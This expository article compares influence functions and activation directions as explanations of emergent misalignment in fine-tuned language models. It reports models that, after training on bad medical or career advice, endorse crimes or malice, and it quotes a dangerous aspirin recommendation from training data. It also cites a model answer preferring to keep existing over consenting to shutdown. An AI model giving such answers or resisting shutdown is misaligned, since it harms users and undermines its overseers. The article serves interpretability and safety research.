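# Training-data attribution and internal representations as explanations of the same model behaviour

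## Two explanations of one behaviour

Training-data attribution and the study of internal representations are two ways of explaining a language model's behaviour. Training-data attribution scores the examples in a model's training data by how much each contributed to a behaviour. Researchers who study internal representations search the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for a pattern that underlies the behaviour. The usual candidate is a direction, a vector in the space of activations that represents a concept or trait. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that separate research communities developed the two sets of methods mostly in isolation, although both rely on the same few techniques.

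Researchers have applied both explanations to a behaviour called emergent misalignment. They take a chat model that behaves well and train it further ("fine-tune" it) on a few thousand medical questions, each paired with a bad answer. In one example from the health data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a user gets nosebleeds after sitting in a sauna. The answer dangerously recommends a daily low-dose aspirin beforehand, to thin the blood, and seeing a doctor only if the bleeding lasts more than twenty minutes. The training data is only about medicine, but the fine-tuned model also behaves badly on other subjects. When it is asked how to raise money fast, or what it would do as ruler of the world, some of its answers endorse crimes or show malice towards people. A similar model, fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice, proposed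 robbing a bank. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran the medical version of the experiment on four open models. Between 20.74% and 35% of the answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% when the medical advice was good.

One explanation for the misbehaviour is the wrong answers in the training data. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on correct answers in the same domains and did not see the misbehaviour, so training on medical questions is not enough to cause it. When they mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers in a dataset of fixed size, the misbehaviour appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong.

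The other explanation is a direction in the activations. The same researchers compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many mostly inactive components, each with its own direction. One component became more active after fine-tuning. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced their misalignment.

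### The two counterfactuals

Each explanation is a claim about what would happen under some change, and the changes are not the same.

For the data, the claim is: *had the training data been different*, the finished model would behave differently. Write $\theta_0$ for the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) before fine-tuning, $D$ for the dataset, $T(\theta_0, D)$ for the weights that training produces, and $R(\theta)$ for the share of answers that show the behaviour. Swapping $D$ for another dataset $D'$ changes that share by

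$$\Delta_{\text{data}} = R\big(T(\theta_0, D')\big) - R\big(T(\theta_0, D)\big).$$

Measuring this requires retraining the model. The result of a training run also depends on chance, such as the order of the examples, so both terms are averages over several runs. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models for each altered dataset. They ranked examples of bad career advice with influence functions, which estimate an example's effect from gradients without retraining, and then retrained to test the ranking. Models trained on the full dataset had a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

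For the activations, the claim is: *were the activations different now*, this same model would answer differently. The weights stay fixed at $\theta_D = T(\theta_0, D)$. The intervention happens while the model computes an answer, and replaces the activation $a_\ell$ at some layer $\ell$ with another value $a'_\ell$:

$$\Delta_{\text{act}} = R\big(\theta_D;\ a_\ell \leftarrow a'_\ell\big) - R(\theta_D).$$

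Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, give an example with a small model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. They computed a direction, the average difference between the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers, and identified the attention heads (units within a layer that carry information between positions in the text) that contributed most to it. They then ran the original model alongside the fine-tuned one and replaced the outputs of the fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original's. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% without retraining. Substituting random heads from the same layers gave 33.5% on average, so the part of the drop specific to the chosen heads is about 11 percentage points, with a confidence interval from roughly 2 to 20. The evidence for the medical model is positive but thin, since it comes from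 nine prompts. In a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the same procedure reduced the rate from 50.7% to 12.5%, while substituting random heads gave no useful reduction.

The retraining runs don't show what changed inside the model, and the head substitution doesn't show which medical answers caused the behaviour.

Either kind of counterfactual also needs to specify what is changed. "The bad career advice caused the misalignment" is true of the dataset as a whole. But when Paulo and colleagues deleted a random fifth of it, the rate of misalignment barely changed, because a random 5% of the examples was enough to produce roughly the full rate. For activations, $a'_\ell$ might be zero, the original model's value, or the old value shifted along a direction, and these three experiments may give different results.

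### From data to answers

Both claims can be true of one model because they concern different points on a single causal chain: data, gradients, weights, activations, answers.

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a training example $z$ with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(z, \theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

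which is low when the model gives the example's answer a high probability. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training takes a small step the other way, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and moves on to the next batch of examples. This is the only place where the data act. Once training is over, a bad medical answer can affect what the model writes only through the weights it helped to shape.

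When the model is in use, a prompt passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector for every position in the text, updates it using the layer's weights, and passes the result on. These vectors are the activations, and the final ones determine the probabilities of the next token. The answer therefore depends on the activations, which depend on the weights and the prompt.

In this account, training on bad answers changed the weights, the changed weights make the toxic-persona component more active, and that component makes the answers more malicious. Training on good data does not make the component more active, and subtracting the component improves the answers of a model trained on bad data.

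Wang and colleagues added the toxic-persona direction to the original GPT-4o and measured the loss on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on all the incorrect-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct-advice ones. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so fine-tuning on incorrect advice could have lowered it by making this direction more active. The result does not establish that it did, or that this was the only way training lowered the loss.

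The chain also does not guarantee that the two explanations fully match. Adding the direction worked on the original GPT-4o, before any fine-tuning on bad advice, so the direction was already there. The medical dataset can therefore explain why it became more active, but not how it formed.

Many of these experiments train only a small set of extra weights. The method is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced: it freezes the pretrained weights and adds a pair of small trainable matrices to each layer. Where a layer used to compute $W_0x$, it now computes

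$$W_0 x + BAx,$$

with $W_0$ of size $k \times d$, $B$ of size $k \times r$, $A$ of size $r \times d$, and the rank $r$ much smaller than $k$ or $d$. Usually $B$ starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so the adapter contributes nothing at first. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, an adapter of rank 32 has about 262,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. This is convenient for both kinds of explanation. Everything that fine-tuning changed sits in $A$ and $B$, so Paulo and colleagues needed gradients for those matrices only, and the untouched original remains available for a comparison like Haseeb and Tahir's.

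### Which training data?

A finished assistant has been through several stages of training with different data and different objectives, and an explanation by data has to specify the stage. Olmo 3 is a useful reference case because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the data and the intermediate models for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the order:

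- Pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely text from the web and from academic documents.
- Mid-training, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by a shorter stage on long documents.
- Supervised fine-tuning, on example conversations.
- Preference training, on pairs of answers to the same prompt.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for them.

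The loss changes during training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the training objectives for OLMo 2, the previous generation. Mid-training applies the prediction loss above to running text. Supervised fine-tuning applies it only to the assistant's tokens, so the user's question affects the gradient but is not a prediction target.

Preference training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), where each example has an accepted answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. In its basic form the loss is

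$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly differences count. (The OLMo 2 version also corrects for the length of the answers.) What matters is the contrast. An accepted answer can be quite harmless and still push a model towards compliance, if the rejected answer beside it is a refusal.

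This seems to happen in practice. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tests which values a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 favours in its answers at each stage of training. The model became safer during supervised fine-tuning and less safe during DPO, and reinforcement learning changed little. After DPO it had also learned to validate a user's psychosis, and the preference pair with the highest attribution score for that behaviour favoured compliance over refusal. But every behaviour has a highest-scoring example, even if that example explains little. The pair with the lowest score favoured refusal, and the scores don't explain why pairs favouring compliance had more effect.

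In the emergent-misalignment experiments, $D$ usually refers to one further round of supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. This small scale makes the experiments easy to rerun, but also quite different from tracing a behaviour through trillions of tokens.

### How researchers measure emergent misalignment

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define emergent misalignment as what happens when fine-tuning on a very narrow task makes a model broadly misaligned, in domains unrelated to the task. Under this definition, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice is not emergently misaligned merely because it gives bad medical advice. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 with a model fine-tuned on insecure code.

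The measurement needs a fixed set of prompts, several sampled answers to each, and a judge, which is a second language model with grading instructions. In the common protocol the judge gives every answer an alignment score and a coherence score from 0 to 100, and an answer is misaligned if alignment is below 30 and coherence above 50. The coherence condition keeps gibberish out of the count. Some researchers report an average score for a trait such as "evil" instead of a share of answers, among them Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, who score training data by its effect on a direction. Those who do report a share differ in the details:

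| Source | Prompts and answers | Judge | Counts as misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 44 prompts | GPT-4o | 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of malice; incoherent, off-topic, satirical and refusing answers replaced by new samples |
| Vetter and colleagues | 8 prompts, 30 answers each | GPT-4o-mini | alignment below 30, coherence above 50 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 44 prompts, 10 answers each | Qwen 3 32B | below 3 on a scale from 0 to 9 |
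| Haseeb and Tahir | 168 prompts, 8 answers each; 9 prompts, 16 answers each, for the head substitution | a DeepSeek model | alignment below 30, coherence at least 70 |

Vetter and colleagues cite a check of the common protocol in which two human annotators agreed with the judge on 91% and 93% of answers when the only choices were aligned and misaligned. But the measured rate of misalignment still depends on the scoring method. Gupta and colleagues rescored one fixed set of answers and got 26.87% or 42.00% misaligned, depending only on whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. Averaging over the judge's probabilities for each score, instead of taking its most likely score, gave 32.71% under either rule. On another set, changing the judge moved the rate from 3.72% to 8.02%. The rate also varies with the prompts, and Haseeb and Tahir's medical model scored 26.8% on the large set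 and 38.9% on the nine prompts.

A baseline should also be subtracted from the misalignment rate. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A rate of a few per cent after training on bad data may therefore be due only to the data being unusual.

So a rate is useful mainly for comparison with other rates from the same prompts and the same judge. The fall from 45% to 40% after deleting data and the fall from 38.9% to 22.9% after substituting heads do not show that changing activations works better than changing the data, because the models, the bad advice, the prompts and the judges all differ.

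### What a comparison has to settle

A fair comparison applies both explanations to the same behaviour in the same model, using the same measure. The first question is whether they identify the same causes. To test this, researchers can rank the training examples by their estimated influence on the behaviour and again by how strongly they activate the direction, then check whether the same examples rank highest and whether removing the top examples in each ranking has the same effect.

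If the rankings differ, one method may be wrong, or both may be right about different steps between the training data and the behaviour. A text can strongly activate a direction without having taught the model anything, and Vetter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own attribution of directions to web documents.

The two explanations can suggest different ways to correct a misbehaving model. A developer can change the data and retrain the model, or leave the weights alone and alter the activations while the model runs. Even when training-data attribution correctly identifies the examples that caused the behaviour, changing those examples may be the less effective fix.

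## What an influence score claims

An influence score estimates how much a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more in training. Paulo and colleagues ranked their examples of bad career advice by these scores. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

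The calculation needs a quantity that varies smoothly with the weights. The share of misaligned answers $R(\theta)$ is unsuitable because it depends on sampled text and a judge's verdicts, so researchers substitute another quantity $f(\theta)$, usually the log-probability that the model gives to one chosen answer, $f(\theta) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$.

### Reweighting one example

Suppose that training finds the weights with the lowest average loss over $N$ examples:

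$$\theta^\star = \arg\min_\theta J(\theta), \qquad J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta).$$

Now give one example $z_m$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best weights become a function of $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big[J(\theta) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta)\big].$$

Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ amounts to adding a second copy of the example, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ to removing it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

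$$\nabla J(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ is also zero. At $\epsilon = 0$ that derivative is

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^\star) = 0,$$

where $H = \nabla^2 J(\theta^\star)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Solving for $d\theta^\star/d\epsilon$ and applying the chain rule to $f$ gives the influence score:

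$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\,\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

The predicted change in $f$ is $\epsilon\,\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)$, so removing the example should change $f$ by $-\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)/N$.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The example's gradient gives the direction in which it pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a movement, which is small in directions where the loss on the whole dataset rises steeply and large where it is nearly flat. The target gradient measures how much that movement changes $f$. An example can have a large gradient and still score zero if the movement it causes doesn't change $f$.

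When $f$ is a log-probability, a positive score means that extra weight on the example makes the answer more likely. The sign flips when $f$ is a loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses the loss on a test example, so a positive score there marks a harmful training example.

### A model with one weight

Fitting a single number $\theta$ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 by squared error is a case small enough to check by hand. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, the best fit is the mean, 4. At that fit, the gradient for an example $x$ is $4 - x$, the Hessian is 1, and if $f$ is $\theta$, the target gradient is also 1.

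The score of the number 10 is therefore $-(4 - 10) = 6$. Removing it should change the fit by $-6/4 = -1.5$, to 2.5, but the actual fit is then 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3. The number 3 has a score of $-1$, so removing it should raise the fit by 0.25. Adding the two predicted changes gives a fit of 2.75 with both numbers removed, but the actual fit is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

Both predictions have the right direction but are too small. The formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, but removing examples also removes their share of the curvature, so the fit moves further than predicted. For a mean, removing $k$ of $N$ numbers changes the fit by exactly $N/(N-k)$ times the predicted amount. That factor is 4/3 for the first removal and 2 for the second. It would be very close to 1 for one example out of five thousand, but 1.25 for a fifth of the data, the share that Paulo and colleagues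 deleted.

Joint removals cause another difficulty, which better arithmetic wouldn't fix. The effect of removing 3 depends on what else is in the dataset. Removing it raises the mean from 4 to 4.33 while 10 is in the data, but lowers it from 2 to 1.5 once 10 is gone, so no single score for 3 can be right in both cases.

### What EK-FAC approximates

In a language model, the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. Even for a single rank-32 adapter on a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, it would have about 69 billion entries, and for the full layer about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$. Grosse and colleagues replace it with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

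They first replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. $G$ keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs, but treats the outputs as linear in the weights. Unlike $H$, it never has negative eigenvalues, so adding a small damping term $\lambda I$ makes it invertible. They also ignore interactions between layers, so each layer has its own, smaller matrix.

Within a layer, the gradient at one token is the product of two vectors: the activation $a$ that enters the layer and the gradient $\delta$ at the layer's output. The layer's curvature is an average over products of these. K-FAC, the method that EK-FAC refines, treats the two vectors as statistically independent, so that the average splits into two factors:

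$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^\top\big] = A \otimes S.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which builds one large matrix from two small ones. Inverting $A \otimes S$ requires only the inverses of $A$ and $S$, which are 4,096 by 4,096 for the layer above. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of this approximation, so the axes of the curvature remain approximate. It replaces the eigenvalues, which give the amount of curvature along each axis, with the average squared gradient measured along that axis from data.

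Researchers then compute $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$ once for each behaviour and take the dot product of the result with the gradient of every candidate training example. The second step now takes the most compute. Computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, so Grosse and colleagues searched about ten million sequences, a fraction of the corpus. They also included only the multilayer perceptron weights, so their scores omit any influence through the attention weights.

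### Convergence and convexity

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the minimum is unique. Both assumptions usually fail for neural networks. Developers stop training early, many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and the Hessian can have zero or negative eigenvalues.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues trained small networks, deleted one random training example at a time, and compared the change in test loss predicted by influence scores with the real change. For a multilayer perceptron that classified handwritten digits, the correlation with retraining from the original starting point was −0.55. For ResNet-20, a larger image network, it was 0.09. These figures rest on only 20 deletions per model, but they do not support the idea that the scores predict the effect of retraining.

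The same scores correlated at 0.98 and 0.81 with a different quantity, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function. Let $\theta^s$ be the weights at the end of training, converged or not, and let $h(\theta, x)$ be the model's output. The function gives the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(h(\theta, x_i),\, h(\theta^s, x_i)\big) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2,$$

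where $D_i$ measures how far the prediction for example $i$ has moved. The finished model is the starting point. The middle term strengthens or weakens one example, and the other two terms penalise any change in the model's other predictions and in its weights. *Steering by Influence*, which applies influence functions to activation steering, restates the consequence: *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for this objective, though only an approximation to retraining.

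An influence score describes a small adjustment to a finished model, not the result of training without the example. Bae and colleagues attribute most of the gap between scores and retraining results to this difference, and only a little to the linear approximation or numerical error. Retraining lets the model settle in a different minimum. It also lets a model that hadn't converged keep learning from all the other examples, which accounted for the largest part of the gap in a small language model.

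The distinction matters for emergent misalignment because the counterfactual of interest is a different fine-tuning run. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits or a wholesale rearrangement of a model's representations. In their test on a model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC matched the proximal function about as well as LiSSA, a much slower iterative method, and better than ignoring the curvature. They left open how well the proximal function itself captures training.

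### Additivity

Researchers predict the effect of removing many training examples by adding up their individual scores. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that the effect of removing a set $A$ is roughly $\sum_{z_i \in A} w_i$, with one number $w_i$ per training example. The paper notes that gradient-based and representation-based attribution methods both rely on this assumption.

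It already fails in the four-number example, and probably fails much more severely in emergent misalignment. Since a random 5% of the bad career advice produces nearly the full effect, removing any one example from the full dataset would change almost nothing. The thousands of individual effects could add up to almost nothing, even though removing all the bad advice removes its effect entirely. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) formally states the general point that two datasets can have identical individual scores and still respond differently when groups of examples are removed. Bae and colleagues found that the error of the linear approximation rises sharply as the share of removed examples grows.

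Additive scores may still be useful for ranking, but they are a poor basis for a statement such as "these hundred examples account for 30% of the misalignment".

### One answer as a stand-in for a behaviour

A behaviour is a tendency over many prompts, but $f$ is usually the log-probability of one answer to one prompt. That probability also depends on things unrelated to the behaviour, such as the answer's subject, length or phrasing.

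The simplest remedy is to average. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. Their target is the mean log-probability of the desired response over 300 such questions:

$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{j=1}^{300}\frac{\log p_\theta(y_j \mid x_j)}{T_j},$$

where $y_j$ is the desired response to question $x_j$ and $T_j$ is its length in tokens. This reduces the weight of any one question's peculiarities. But it still measures how likely the model finds a set of prepared answers, and not how often it would write such answers itself, and Luo and colleagues found that deleting or upweighting the selected examples did not reliably move abstention in the predicted direction. Concept Influence, the method of Kowal and colleagues, replaces the prepared answer with a direction in the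 activations.

### Shared words or shared meaning

A training text might get a high score only because it shares words with the test answer. Grosse and colleagues found clear cases of this. In one of their test answers, an assistant asked to consent to being shut down replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For their 810-million-parameter model, the top-ranked texts included two that shared words with this answer but had little to do with its subject: a passage on Anglican churches in colonial America and one on an Israeli coalition government with "no right to continue existing".

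The same method gave quite different results for the 52-billion-parameter model on the same answer. The highest-scoring text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks why the crew must leave, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) also describes a test in which researchers translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish and scored the English texts against the translations. The influence across languages was considerably stronger in larger models, and shared English wording can't explain that.

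Since the method was the same throughout, at least part of the reliance on wording seems to come from the models. Under the reinterpretation by Bae and colleagues, a score describes how a small adjustment to the particular model being studied would affect an answer. If a small model generalises from one text to another through shared phrases, then a score that follows shared phrases is correct, although it is not very informative about meaning.

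In large models, influence also depended on the order of phrases in the training text. A text had substantial influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer, and reversing them brought the influence close to zero. A text that states the relevant fact can therefore still have a score near zero.

None of these examples has a known right answer, so we can't use them to distinguish a flaw in the method from a tendency of the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, created a benchmark that has one. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. The model could have learned that value only from the documents about the function. They then asked about the function in a format those documents never used, and counted how many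 of the right documents each method ranked at the top.

EK-FAC recovered 70% of the right documents when there was one per fact, but 45% when there were fifty differently worded documents per fact. TRAK, a less compute-intensive method that compresses gradients by random projection, fell from about 90% to below 10%. Yu and colleagues also added distractors, documents that copy the format of the question but concern an irrelevant function. These lowered EK-FAC's recall and reduced TRAK's almost to zero, as one would expect if the scores follow surface form. But BM25, an ordinary keyword search, did well throughout because the function's unusual name appears in both the question and the right documents. The gradient methods were missing the words that mattered, so giving too much weight to wording does not quite explain their errors.

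Yu and colleagues trace part of the failure to the loss. If the model gives a training token the probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = (1 - p)\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{nlo}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{nlo}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Once the model has learned the fact, $p$ is close to 1 at the token that states it, so that token contributes almost nothing to the score, and the rest of the document outweighs it. Using the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nlo}}$ and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. One relevant document moved from rank 582 of 1,000 to first place.

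The factor $1 - p$ is correct under the derivation, since one more copy of a fact would change the model very little when $p$ is already high. But people usually want to know which documents the model learned the fact from, and that learning happened while $p$ was still low. On a separate benchmark, the changed loss also improved predictions of what happens after retraining by up to 4.9 times, so the gain isn't limited to finding documents that look relevant.

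Averaging over many queries should also help, because the wording varies from query to query while the behaviour stays the same. Consistent with this, one of the training examples that Luo and colleagues found to score as promoting abstention pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal. It shares little vocabulary with a target question about when artificial intelligence will take over the world. But they did not compare their ranking with one from a single query, so how much the averaging contributes is unknown.

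### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian. They consider a whole distribution of weights around the finished model and ask how the average of $f$ over that distribution changes when an example gains weight. By a standard result from statistical physics, the answer is a covariance:

$$\text{BIF}(z_i, f) = -\,\text{Cov}\big(\mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta),\, f(\theta)\big).$$

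To estimate the Bayesian influence function, one takes noisy gradient steps that stay near the trained weights and records the loss on every training example and every query along the way. If the losses on a training example and a query rise and fall together, training on that example should help with that query. For the four numbers, with the fit as $f$, this gives the same prediction as before, a change of −1.5 when 10 is removed. In general, the damped influence function is the leading term of the Bayesian one, which also includes higher-order effects.

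The covariance takes little computation for single tokens. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, Kreer and colleagues found the strongest links between words that share a meaning, such as "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals". This is the most direct evidence that influence can follow meaning at the level of words, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. In retraining tests, the Bayesian scores matched EK-FAC on image classifiers but did worse on a small fine-tuned language model, where the sampling is harder.

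### Testing scores by retraining

The most direct way to check a score is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without the example and measuring the change. This takes another training run for each example tested, and the effects are tiny. Grosse and colleagues plotted influences on eight test answers for the 52-billion-parameter model. No single training sequence would raise the log-probability of any of these answers by 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. Random variation between training runs can hide a change of that size.

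Datamodels avoid this problem by changing many examples at once. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the data, then fit a function that predicts a model's output from the list of examples it was trained on. The linear version gives each example one coefficient. Fitting the function takes a great many training runs, so for large models researchers mainly use datamodels as a benchmark for scores that need less compute.

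The linear datamodeling score makes that comparison. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, define it as follows. Draw $M$ random subsets of one fixed size, often half the data. For a query $q$ and a subset $S$, let $G_q(S)$ be the attribution method's prediction, normally the sum of the scores of the examples in $S$, and let $F_q(S)$ be the average output of models retrained on $S$. The score is the rank correlation between the two, averaged over $Q$ queries:

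$$\text{LDS} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\text{Spearman}\Big(\{G_q(S_m)\}_{m=1}^{M},\ \{F_q(S_m)\}_{m=1}^{M}\Big).$$

A value of 1 means that the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means that its order is no better than chance. The size of the predicted changes plays no part. For the four numbers, keeping two at a time gives:

| Numbers kept | Predicted fit | Actual fit |
|---|---|---|
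| 1, 2 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, 3 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| 1, 10 | 4.75 | 5.5 |
| 2, 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 3, 10 | 5.25 | 6.5 |

The predicted order is correct, so the linear datamodeling score is 1, even though each predicted change from the original fit of 4 is half the true change. A high score therefore supports using a method to choose between datasets of equal size, but not relying on its estimate of how much a behaviour will change.

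Scores for language models are well below 1. Dagli and colleagues trained language models from scratch and also fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model on several instruction datasets. Some of their results:

| Method | Basis of the score | Pretraining, 897M parameters | Fine-tuning on Alpaca | Fine-tuning on FLAN | Fine-tuning on SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | compressed gradients | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
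| TF-IDF | shared words | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| AirRep | learned text representations | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| STRIDE | simulated changes in activations | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

STRIDE is the paper's own method. The SafeRLHF column deserves little weight because it rests on only five subsets. The comparison omits EK-FAC but includes LoGRA, an influence function with compressed gradients, which does about as well as counting shared words on three of the four datasets. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested other tasks and also found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings.

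Some of the shortfall is noise in the yardstick. Two models trained on the same subset differ by chance, and this pulls the measured correlation towards zero. If $\lambda$ is the variance between such runs divided by the variance between subsets (not the damping term above), and each subset gets $R$ runs, Vary and colleagues show that

$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

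The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves almost identically in their experiments. They estimate $\lambda$ at 3.43 for an image classifier, so using a single run per subset would cut the measured score by more than half. For GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, they estimate it at 0.39, so a single run lowers the score by only about 15%. Noise at these levels cannot explain scores near 0.1. $\lambda$ would have to be 24 to reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to a measured 0.16 with one run per subset.

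Differences between implementations also seem to matter little, at least at small scale. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, used 400 retrainings of GPT-2 and reports scores for EK-FAC and two related methods comparable to the published ones.

A developer would also use a ranking to delete its top examples, not a random half of the dataset, and a method that orders random subsets poorly might still get the extremes right. *LoRIF* (2026) tests this on GPT-2 by deleting between 128 and 58,146 of 232,585 text blocks from the top or the bottom of two rankings. The ranking with the better linear datamodeling score also did slightly better in the three larger deletions. But a smaller dataset means fewer training steps, so shorter training causes part of any change from the full-data model. The comparison by Paulo and colleagues largely avoids this problem because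 it removed the same number of examples from each group of models, either the most influential fifth of the bad advice or the least influential fifth. The two groups' misalignment rates still differed by about 15 percentage points.

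## What a probe or a steering vector claims

An influence score predicts what would happen if the training data changed, while a direction in the activations supports predictions about the finished model. Which predictions a direction supports depends on how researchers found it and what they tested.

### Finding a direction

Let $h$ be the activation at a chosen layer, and take two sets of texts: $D^+$, which show the behaviour, and $D^-$, which don't. A probe is a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart from $h$ alone. The usual choice is logistic regression,

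$$p(\text{behaviour} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

which fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to labelled examples, with a penalty on large weights. The vector $w$ is the probe's direction.

A simpler method subtracts one average activation from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x).$$

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, computed such vectors for traits ranging from empathy to sarcasm. They prompted a model with opposite instructions for each trait and averaged the activations over its answers. The method fails if the model won't produce the examples; one of their two models refused to write "evil" answers, so they took that vector from a fine-tuned variant. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that the average steers better when the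 differences between individual pairs of texts point the same way.

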